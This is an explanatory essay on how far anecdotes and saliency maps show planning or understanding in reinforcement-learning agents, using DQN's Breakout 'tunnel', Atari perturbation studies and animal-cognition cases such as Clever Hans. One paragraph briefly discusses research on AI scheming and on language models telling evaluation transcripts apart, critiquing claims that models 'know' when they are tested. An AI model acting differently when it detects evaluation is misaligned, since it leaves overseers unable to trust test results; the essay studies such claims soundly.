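# Misleading anecdotes and saliency maps as evidence for cognition in reinforcement-learning agents

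## What it takes to show that a trained agent plans, understands or checks itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The best-known examples play games, such as Atari's Breakout, Go and hide-and-seek in a simulated room. People who build and watch these programs have often described them in psychological terms, saying that a program "discovered" a strategy, "used tools", had an "insight" or stopped to reconsider its own reasoning. Such statements are cognition claims, meaning that they go beyond what the program did and assert that it plans, understands, has insight or evaluates itself. The evidence for them is frequently an anecdote, which is one or a few runs picked out afterwards, or a saliency map, which is a heatmap of the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. Such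 evidence can accompany a true claim but isn't enough to establish one, for reasons that psychologists worked out in studies of animals long before anyone trained a neural network.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

An agent is a program that learns from reward by acting in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a screen, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which in many games is zero most of the time. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as a single game. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. Many parts of training are random, from the initial weights to the moves the agent tries, and a starting number called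 the seed determines the random values. Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce different agents, which sometimes behave quite differently.

Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. The quantity it estimates is the return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant reward count for less. Suppose that an agent in a maze earns a reward of 1 for passing through a locked door, and that it needs a key to open the door. Let γ be 0.9. If the agent holds the key and stands ten steps from the reward, its state is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it stands on the same square without the key, and fetching the key adds twenty steps, the state is worth 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. A common family of learning algorithms finds such numbers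 by nudging the estimate for each state towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Over thousands of episodes the reward at the door seeps back, square by square, to the route that leads to the key.

A trained agent can turn away from a door, collect a key and come back without foresight, that is, without choosing actions because of their predicted later consequences. At each step, it may only be moving towards the position with the higher learned value. That value reflects later consequences because training adjusted it over many earlier episodes that ended at the door.

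Other systems look ahead because engineers gave them a search procedure. Such a program uses a model of the game to try out sequences of moves, scores where they lead and then chooses a move. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines trained networks that propose moves and score positions with a search that simulates how the game might continue. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, a philosopher's comparison of AlphaGo with problem-solving animals, Halina (2021) notes that the policy network, which proposes moves, won 85% of its games without search against Pachi, a Go program of advanced amateur strength. So good play does not show whether a search produced it. A network without an engineered search may also have learned to do something similar internally, which is even harder to detect.

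### Four claims about one agent

Reports of trained agents tend to conflate four claims of very different strength. For the maze agent, the weakest claim is that it fetched the key before going to the door in one recorded episode, which a video is enough to prove.

Evidence that an agent reliably fetches a key in order to open a door should include the number of episodes in which it does so, out of the total, in mazes it did not see in training and with agents trained from several seeds. It should also include cases where the key isn't needed. If the agent still goes for the key when the door is already open, it has a habit of fetching keys, and "fetches the key in order to open the door" is a bad description of its behaviour, however regular that behaviour is.

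A claim about the internal process goes further, for example that the network represents a route through the key to the door and chooses its next step based on that route. Counting successes cannot settle this, because an agent that merely follows its value function succeeds too. A situation in which the two processes lead to different actions can help, as can an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the game, the input or the network made to see what changes as a result. Researchers who study animal behaviour have long worked under the same requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who argued in 1990 that identifying the mental state behind an action requires finding out what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in specified ways.

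The last step is to decide whether a psychological term applies. Even if researchers had shown that the network represents the route, whether this counts as "planning", or shows that the agent "understands" keys, would depend on how those words are defined, and people who agree about every experiment may still disagree about that. A definition helps if it is strict enough to rule some behaviour out. Psychologists have defined insight, in a wording that Halina quotes, as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error", and plenty of impressive behaviour does not meet that definition. Similarly, an agent that halts halfway to the door and turns back has checked itself only if some assessment of its own reasoning or chances of success caused it to turn.

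Problems arise when researchers use a cognitive term such as "know" as soon as they make a first observation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of research into covert, strategic misbehaviour ("scheming") by AI systems, describes a paper which reported that language models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from other transcripts at better than chance. The paper's title said that models often "know" when they are being evaluated, but the experiment measured how well they sort transcripts. Summerfield and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, an image classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes would know whether its own computer is indoors.

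### Rival explanations that recur

A rival explanation is a simpler account that predicts the same observed behaviour. Six are common, and all six could apply to the maze agent.

Reward-shaped habit is the first explanation to consider, because engineers built the mechanism for it into these agents. The agent reached the key by accident in early episodes, reward followed, and training strengthened whatever actions had come before. The animal counterpart is operant conditioning. A cat in a puzzle box first opens it by accident, and over many trials the successful movements become more likely until the cat opens the box at once.

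An agent can score well without understanding its task by following a cue that happens to accompany success. If the key was the only yellow object in every training maze, the agent may have learned to approach yellow things. It would still score perfectly in new mazes with the same colour scheme, so a high score on new levels is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

The physics of a simulated world can also have bugs. For example, a collision with the wall beside a key might throw the agent through the door, so that the key plays no part in its success. A human viewer, knowing what keys are for, will assume that the agent went to the key in order to open the door.

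When a system uses a search procedure that engineers wrote, it does look ahead, but the agent may well not have learned to plan.

The ability may also have been present before the training under study. If the network was first trained to imitate human players, who routinely fetch keys, reinforcement learning may only have made that behaviour more frequent. Only a comparison with the network before reinforcement learning can show whether this training created the behaviour. This matters especially for language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

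Finally, observers select which episodes to report. An agent that acts half at random for ten thousand episodes will sometimes do something that looks brilliant, and people share those episodes. The ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s suffered badly from this kind of selection. Washoe, a chimpanzee whose keepers taught her sign language, famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan for the first time. Summerfield and colleagues point out that her observers had no estimate of how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then set out to document every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unwittingly prompting the signs. He also asked whether apes simply produced signs for food or tickles until they got what they wanted. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands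 for an orange.

### Why animal psychologists came to distrust anecdotes

Terrace had repeated a discovery from Berlin. In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Clever Hans, that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with its hoof and appeared to read, spell, tell the date and recognise musical notes. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate tricks and found none. Many people took this as a ruling that the horse could think, though the commission had not set out to answer that question.

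The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the tests. *Clever Hans* describes the decisive one, in which the horse saw a number on a card that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans gave 3 correct answers out of 31, compared with 29 out of 31 when the questioners knew the result. Tests with large blinders indicated that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not.

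The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the expected number. Pfungst later played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number, and saw the same kind of movement in 23 of 25 people. It seldom reached a millimetre. Summerfield and colleagues name an exhalation as the cue, but Pfungst tested breathing and found that it made no difference. Hans's remarkable skill was in reading movements that the circus manager had missed, rather than in arithmetic.

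Hans's admirers had run controls too, and these are the most instructive part of the case for anyone who tests a trained agent. Von Osten believed that the horse heard his inner speech. When he stopped the horse's ears or his own nose and mouth, 19 out of 20 answers were wrong, as he had predicted. Pfungst repeated the test, got some right answers, and attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion. A control separates two explanations only if it removes what one of them depends on, and the first blinders did not reliably block the horse's sight. They were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked round the edge. He answered 72% of those doubtful trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse didn't need its eyes.

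In 1894, ten years before the Hans affair, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan stated the field's best-known rule, Morgan's canon, which is that we should not interpret an action as the work of a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and Morgan had seen how this began. In the account that Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reprints, Tony was looking out over the wall and happened to put his head under the latch. He withdrew it, looked out elsewhere and only then found the gate swinging open. He learned the trick through repetition. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might well have thought that Tony understood latches.

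Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, says it is a misrepresentation to present the canon, as textbooks often do, as an attack on the anecdotes of George Romanes, an earlier collector of stories about animal intelligence. The canon is also more than a preference for simple theories. Morgan warned, in a line that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes, that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Measures of simplicity can also conflict, because the hypothesis with the fewest mental processes may require the most evolutionary changes. The encyclopedia's entry suggests a narrower use that also suits machines, which is to rule out a basic mechanism first where there is independent evidence that the subject has it. For a reinforcement-learning agent, that evidence is as good as it could be, because the mechanism is in the training code.

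The case of Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, shows that careful people can miss a rival explanation. In 2002, researchers at Oxford offered her a straight wire and a hooked one to see which she would use to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She had never encountered wire before, and follow-up work made it seem unlikely that she was applying a learned or inherited routine. Textbooks came to present her hook-bending as an example of insight. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, recounts that the feat seemed even more striking once it emerged that most children do not solve the same task until about age eight.

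Biologists already knew in 2002 that wild New Caledonian crows made hooked tools from forked twigs, but the few episodes they had seen involved carving and no bending. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows that made hooked tools in field aviaries deliberately bent the shafts. One of them wedged the stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, exactly as Betty had done. Betty herself came from the wild as a young bird, so she may have been following a routine that she brought with her. The paper adds that a simple control, a task in which the wire did not need bending, would have permitted a stronger inference at the time.

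A fact about Betty's species that nobody could have looked up in 2002 overturned the textbook interpretation of her behaviour. For a trained agent, the corresponding facts are its training data, reward and earlier versions. Its developers can in principle keep all of these, so they have less excuse than the Oxford team for leaving this rival explanation unexamined.

### The opposite mistake

None of this proves the simpler explanation. Rutz and colleagues say their observations do not rule out that Betty had some causal understanding. In later trials with aluminium strips, she bent straight pieces and partly straightened U-shaped ones. The researchers consider rooks the better case for spontaneous hook-making, because rooks have not been seen using foraging tools in the wild.

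Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* lists a series of critiques that have not reduced the canon's influence on the study of animal minds. The term "null hypothesis" is one source of confusion. In statistics, the design of the experiment justifies treating the hypothesis of no effect as the default. But "it is only associative learning" is a substantive theory about what goes on inside an animal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Andrews and Huss's argument that sceptics must give a reason for treating it as the default. Morgan added in 1903 that the canon does not exclude higher processes where there is independent evidence that the animal has them, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *C. Lloyd Morgan*.

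Some evidence of this kind comes from New Caledonian crows, Betty's own species. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* describes an experiment in which crows earned rewards for choosing pieces of card of a particular size and, separately, for tearing card into pieces of any size. With no template in view and no reward for getting the size right, they then tore pieces that matched the relative size of the pieces they had been rewarded for choosing. The richer explanation, that the crows worked from a remembered template, predicts this match, whereas a tearing habit alone would have produced pieces of any size.

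A sceptic about the maze agent must also make testable predictions. If the agent fetches the key purely out of habit, a wall across its usual corridor should leave it stuck, or at least send it through a new round of trial and error. If it instead takes the shortest open detour on its first attempt, in mazes unlike any it was trained on, the sceptic can still propose a subtler habit, but must then predict how an agent with that habit would behave in further tests.

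## The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player loses a life for each missed ball. The Atari version ends when the player has lost five lives or scored 864 points, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026). DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned the game from the pixels on the screen and the score. The first version, presented in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), averaged 168 points. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described a stronger version in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015).

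Google's blog post *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) brought the paper's claim about long-term strategy to the public. DQN had beaten earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games, and according to the post, it had come up with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" in some of them. In the post's example, Breakout, DQN had learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall first, so that the ball could bounce around at the back and knock out bricks from behind. The post included a video from the paper of the agent playing, but a video can't show how reliably an agent digs tunnels, or why.

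Google also wrote that such strategies let DQN reach the maximum attainable score, again with Breakout as the example. This is hard to reconcile with DQN's published average of 401 points (±27), less than half the maximum of 864. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that a rebuilt version of the program averaged 339 (±86) over 30 games. Both agents scored well, but neither had mastered the game.

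### How delayed reward can dig a tunnel

DQN learns a value function of a particular kind. For each state s and action a, it estimates Q(s, a), the return that will follow if the agent takes action a now and the best available actions afterwards. The state is a stack of the four most recent images. After each step, the agent knows which action it took, what reward r it received and which state s′ came next, and it corrects its estimate with the Q-learning rule:

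Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, γ is the discount factor, and α scales the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward received with the highest estimate for the next state. When the agent plays, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

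A toy version of Breakout shows how this rule can produce a tunnel. Each time the ball comes down, the agent chooses whether to aim at the column of bricks at the side of the wall or at the middle. Every brick earns 1 point. Once the side column is empty, a ball aimed there gets behind the wall and earns 20 points by bouncing around, and then the game ends. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate completely.

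The first time a ball gets through by luck, the estimate for aiming at an empty side column becomes 20. The next time the agent knocks out the last brick of that column, the estimate for doing so becomes 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. With two bricks left it becomes 18.1, and with three left, 17.29. Aiming at the middle also earns one point but leaves the side column as it was, so with three bricks left its estimate settles at 16.56. The agent will therefore aim at the side from the start, even though it only compares two numbers at each turn.

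Nothing in this calculation represents a tunnel. The labels "three bricks left" and "two bricks left" are for the reader, and arbitrary codes would produce the same values. The 20 points affect the agent's first choice only because earlier games ended with them, not because the agent simulates future bounces.

The real game makes this easier in one respect, because the agent earns points for each side brick as soon as the ball hits it, whereas an agent that fetches a key has to walk away from the door. DQN also stores its experience and trains on random samples of it, so a single lucky breakthrough can lead to many corrections.

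The design of DQN also limits what kind of plan it could have. The program acts once every four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, so the four images it receives as input cover about a quarter of a second. It can't decide to dig on one bounce and remember the decision on the next. If it has anything like a plan, the network must compute it again at each step from the current images, which show any half-dug column.

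"Far-sighted" is thus ambiguous, because it can describe an agent whose choices reflect later reward but that has no foresight. The *Nature* paper used the game Pong to illustrate that learned values anticipate reward. According to the figure legend, reposted on the blog archimedes, the value of pressing "down" falls to −0.9 when pressing it would lose the ball. After the agent returns the ball, the expected reward keeps rising until the ball reaches the opponent's edge and the agent is about to score.

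The trained network may do more than the rule requires. For example, some of its layers may compute where the ball will go. A simpler explanation is also possible, in which the paddle returns the ball in much the same way each time, so the ball keeps hitting much the same part of the wall and eventually makes a hole there, even if the network has learned no preference for holes.

### Breakout with the furniture moved

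Changing a game and letting an agent play on without further training can show what the agent has learned. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) did this with several variations of Breakout in *Schema Networks*. They wanted to promote a rival design, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans by searching backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. They compared it with A3C, which, like DQN, learns without a model of the game. They did not test DQN, so their results are only indirect evidence about the tunnel.

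The researchers trained A3C on the standard layout and then tested it on four new ones. With the paddle raised by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points and the Schema Network averaged 41. With an extra wall in the middle of the screen, the averages were 9.6 and 35, and with a single group of bricks that reappeared in random places, they were 6.8 and 21. In a version with no bricks and three balls to keep in the air, they were −39 and −0.1. When the researchers also gave A3C information about the objects on the screen, its average rose to 11 with the raised paddle and to −18 with the three balls, but barely changed in the other two versions.

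Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had not learned how the paddle controls the ball. But they report no score for A3C on the standard layout, so it is unclear how much of its skill it lost. A3C may have barely learned the original game, since it had trained on only 200,000 frames. The averages also cover only the best two of five training runs, with a spread of ±20 around the 0.6. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) avoids this problem. It trains a separate agent on each Breakout variant, tests it on all the others, and reports each score as a percentage of what the expert trained on that variant achieves.

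Another experiment by Kansky and colleagues is more relevant to the tunnel claim because it tests aim. In training, bricks of six colours earned a point, bricks of two other colours cost a point, and the bricks were placed at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one half of the wall and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned what the colours mean and could direct the ball should have aimed for the good half. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points. A3C averaged −3.8 from images alone and 1.6 with the object information, and the researchers saw no sign that it preferred either half. Both systems had trained until they stopped improving, so too little training is a less likely explanation here. The spreads, between 4 and 8 points, are wide enough for the results to overlap.

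### Recoloured balls and lazy opponents

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) modified the Atari games themselves. The source code isn't public, so they overwrote values in the console's working memory while a game was running, which let them recolour objects, stop cars or remove enemies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of these modifications to test agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games.

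Blüml and colleagues' argument depends on making games easier. If an agent does worse in a harder game, it may just adapt poorly, as people often do. If it does worse in a game that people find no harder, they argue, it must have relied on a shortcut. To check which changes made a game no harder for people, they recruited people online to practise one of 15 games, play it for 15 minutes and then play an altered version for another 15. The final analysis covered 128 people. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its score in 10 of them.

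The Breakout results below are averages that exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly.

| Player | Original game | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| MDQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
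| Human novices | 8 | – | 10 |
| Random play | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four agents that had scored between 123 and 391 points (DQN, i-DQN, MDQN and PPO) fell to 15 or fewer because the paddle and ball had changed colour. This is strong evidence that their skill was narrow. The comparison with people needs some care, because everyone played the altered version last, after more practice, and their rise from 8 to 10 points is well within the uncertainty. IMPALA lost three quarters of its score but still scored about seven times as many points as the novices.

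### What a lower score can show

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents select "the right actions for the wrong reasons". The recolouring test cannot support a conclusion that strong for Breakout. An agent has to see the ball whether it digs a tunnel deliberately or just returns the ball out of habit, so both kinds of agent will fail if the new colour hides the ball from the network. Pfungst's blinders could show that Clever Hans needed to see because the rival theory implied that he didn't, but no theory of the tunnel implies that DQN can play without locating the ball.

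Ordinary PPO's score probably fell from 391 to 4 because of how the network reads pixels. The same study also included PPO agents that did not receive the raw picture. For one of them, a preprocessing step marked each object with a plain mask, which removed the colours. This agent used the same learning algorithm and learned from the same game, but its score barely changed, from 259 in the original game to 256 with the red paddle and ball. The test did not examine any strategy either agent may have had for choosing where to send the ball.

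Pong provides a better test. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent could use the opponent's paddle as a cue to the ball's height. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, but the ball looks and moves as before. An agent that tracks the ball should do as well as ever, while one that relies on the opponent's paddle should start to miss. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. A motionless opponent is also unfamiliar, so the drop doesn't prove that the agents relied on the paddle, but here at least the two explanations predicted different scores.

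An agent can score zero on a modified game even though it learned an effective strategy for the original. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the average human score rose from 2,344 to 12,200, and PPO's fell from 1,838 to 0. PPO had learned to punch monkeys, which earns about 4.5 times as many points as reaching the joey, the goal described in the manual. PPO agents trained on the monkey-free version from the beginning also scored 0.

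So a drop in score shows that a skill depends on whatever the researchers changed. Finding out whether DQN had a tunnelling strategy would require looking at its tunnels in the game it had learned. Researchers could first count how often agents from several seeds open a side column before clearing much of the rest of the bricks, and compare that with how often a simple program does so by returning every ball without aiming. If the agents do it no more often than the program, the tunnel is a by-product of returning the ball.

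If they do it more often, the next step would be to present pairs of screens with the ball and paddle in the same positions, but with a nearly open column on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that works towards the gap should aim left in the first and right in the second. This would establish a strategy in the modest sense that the agent's behaviour reliably depends on the state of the wall, but Q-learning could produce it without foresight, since half-dug columns are common in training. To support a claim of foresight, researchers would need to test the agent on walls that training never produced, where learned values and a prediction of the ball's path would lead to different shots. One way to build such walls is to move bricks, which researchers later did to check what a saliency map seemed to show about the tunnel.

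## How saliency maps of Atari agents are made and read

A video of an agent playing Breakout shows where the ball went, but not which parts of the screen affected the agent's choices. Saliency maps are meant to show this by colouring the parts that matter most to the network's output. What the colours mean depends on how the researchers calculated them. It is narrower than the claim that the agent is concentrating on its tunnel, which a viewer will readily make if a half-dug column of bricks lights up.

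### Four ways to make a map

A Jacobian map shows how steeply the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. For an image s and an output f(s), the salience of pixel i is

Sᵢ = |∂f(s)/∂sᵢ|

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to a network with one branch that estimates the value of the state, V(s), and another that estimates the advantage of each action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). They reported that, in the racing game Enduro, the value branch "pays attention" to the road, particularly to the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage branch did so only when a car was immediately ahead.

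A Jacobian map can mislead because derivatives describe only the effects of tiny changes. Suppose an output rises with the ball's brightness up to 0.5 and then levels off. If the ball's brightness is 1, the derivative is zero and the ball looks unimportant on the map, even though deleting it would change the output.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found Jacobian maps hard to interpret and introduced perturbation maps, which measure the effect of blurring a small patch. They trained their agents with A3C, which produces an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function). For each location they built an altered image

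I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where I is the current image, B is a blurred copy, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a mask that is largest at the chosen location and fades towards zero around it, so I′ is blurred there and sharp elsewhere. They then ran the network on both images and calculated

S(actor) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²  and  S(critic) = ½ (V − V′)²

Here uₐ is the actor's raw score for action a, before the network converts the scores into probabilities, and V is the critic's estimate. Primes mark the values for the blurred image. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down gives a map, with the actor's salience in blue and the critic's in red.

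Here is an invented example from Pong with three possible actions:

| Blurred patch | Up | Down | Stay | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – |
| Ball | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Side wall | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Opponent's paddle | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The ball's salience is ½ (0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.5. Blurring the ball lowers the probability of "up" from 73% to 45%, though "up" is still the most likely action. Blurring the opponent's paddle raises every raw score by 1, which gives the paddle three times the ball's salience. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so blurring the paddle doesn't change what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they gave sharper maps, but this means that a bright spot need not affect behaviour.

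Object maps work with whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, located each object in Ms. Pac-Man by sliding a small picture of it across the screen until it matched. They then painted over the object with the background colour and calculated

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where sₒ is the image without the object. If the agent's chosen action is worth 10 with a ghost on the screen and 14 without it, the ghost gets −4. Unlike a squared difference, this number shows the direction of the effect. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists object maps among the available methods.

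An attention map requires a network with a layer that calculates weights for different positions in each image. Positions with larger weights contribute more to later layers. Researchers display these weights directly. The weights show what information the network passed on, but not how it used that information.

### What Greydanus and colleagues saw

Greydanus and colleagues made videos of their saliency maps from three 2,000-frame episodes and noted whatever stood out. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the agent lined up such a shot, its own paddle was salient but the ball was not. They concluded that it was exploiting the game's predictability by carrying out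 a precise series of actions it had learned would win the point.

The ball may also have low salience because these agents keep information from earlier frames in memory, while the blur affects only the current frame. If that information already predicted the ball's path, blurring the ball would change little, however much the agent's moves depended on it. In the workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the agent ignored the ball "probably because" the ball and the opponent move deterministically. The later version omits "probably" but reports no test of this explanation. One could test whether the agent tracks the ball by deflecting it slightly in mid-rally, since an agent that tracks it would adjust and a memorised series of actions would miss.

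In Space Invaders, the researchers could not tell by watching whether the agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or picked out individual ones. In the saliency maps, a single alien lit up for the actor and then for the critic before the agent shot it. The researchers called this "a sophisticated aiming strategy". The maps bear on this question because an agent that sprays shots would not need to depend on one particular alien. But a few striking sequences cannot show how often this happens. Measuring that would require counting how many shots hit the alien that had been most salient beforehand.

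The researchers had expected likely tunnel sites in Breakout to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall lit up suddenly and stayed lit for about 70 frames, and they wrote that the agent enters and exits a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. But this saliency was for the critic, and in A3C the actor chooses the moves. The map shows that the estimated value had come to depend on the left of the wall. In the toy version of Breakout described earlier, the value also depends on how many bricks are left in the side column, even though that agent has no modes.

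The sudden glow may also come partly from the way salience is calculated. Suppose that blurring a patch always lowers the critic's estimate by 10%. The patch's salience is then 0.5 when the estimate is 10 and 2 when the estimate is 20, so it becomes four times as bright merely because the agent expects more points. Greydanus and colleagues recognised a similar problem in another experiment. When they shrank the agent's memory values by 1%, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they cautioned that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

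To see how salience develops, they saved versions of each agent every ten million frames during training and mapped them on the same images. In Breakout, the salience was scattered at first and later concentrated on the ball and paddle for the actor and on the upper left of the wall for the critic. This comparison shows that training created the pattern, since the untrained network did not produce it on the same images.

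Their maps also helped find faults. The Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps showed no salience on the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, which explained the problem. An agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it had no direct penalty to learn from.

### Planted hints

The best evidence for perturbation maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what the maps should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new networks to imitate that agent's moves. Control networks received the same training but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames, both kinds of agent played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished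 them in all three games, and the hint pixels lit up for the agents that had learned to use them.

They also showed videos of the two kinds of Breakout agent to 31 students and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 48% chose the agent that relied on hints and 35% chose the control. After the students saw the same videos with maps, those shares changed to 26% and 58%. All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing. However, many said they switched because one agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

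This is good evidence that a perturbation map can reveal dependence on a small, fixed patch of the screen, and it is the kind of evidence Pfungst obtained when he found that Clever Hans needed to see his questioner. It gives much less support to the claims about aiming and tunnelling, because in those cases the researchers had no independent knowledge of what the network was doing. The claim that a network uses certain pixels is also far simpler than the claim that it uses them to carry out a plan.

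### Relevance and the growth of a tunnel

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) drew a bolder conclusion about strategy from another kind of map. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the pixels, so if the output is 12, the pixels' shares add up to 12. It works backwards from the output, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed.

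Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six DQN networks on Breakout, saved each one at 200 stages of training, and measured the relevance of the ball, the paddle and any cleared bricks in the outermost columns, which they called the tunnel. They divided each measurement by the average relevance of the whole frame, to allow for the higher outputs of better-trained networks. The ball became relevant first, the paddle soon after, and the tunnel after about 50 stages, roughly when the networks began to dig. The researchers took this to show "the unfolding of strategic behavior". They added that a heatmap makes it evident from just one game that the agent "purposely wants to build a tunnel".

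Their appendix gives reason for doubt, because the tunnel did not show up at all in gradient maps of the same six networks. They preferred the relevance maps as clearer, and argued that gradients measure what would change the output, whereas relevance measures what produced it. That may be right, but a researcher who had made only gradient maps would have found no sign of the supposed strategy.

Some of the tunnel's relevance may also come from the method. Cleared bricks leave black pixels, which have the value zero, so the usual rule would give them no relevance. For the lowest layer, the researchers therefore used a rule that distributes relevance according to the network's weights, regardless of pixel values. Each neuron in that layer covers a patch eight pixels wide, so a neuron that responds to bricks beside the tunnel also assigns relevance to the tunnel.

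The trained agent also got stuck if it lost the ball late in a game with its paddle at the edge of the screen. It kept pressing "right" when it needed to press "fire" to launch a new ball. Nothing on the screen changed, so it kept doing this until a random action freed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledged that the agent lacked "some deep understanding of the game", and even that one could attribute all the intelligence to the design of the training process.

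The same paper contains a much better-supported reading of a heatmap. An image classifier recognised horses with high accuracy, but its heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These tests could have refuted the claim that the classifier relied on the tag, but the researchers ran no such test of the claim about the tunnel.

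### Forty-six claims

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers that cited work introducing one of the four kinds of map, to find out how common untested readings were. Eleven of the papers used maps to support claims about what an agent was doing. They contained 46 such claims, all about Atari games. All 46 treated salience as a sign of what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

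Only 11 of the 90 papers contributed claims, so the survey does not show that most researchers who cited these methods misused them. The sample is also lopsided, with 17 claims from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. None of those eight counts as tested, because the planted hints tested the method rather than the claims about Pong, Space Invaders or Breakout.

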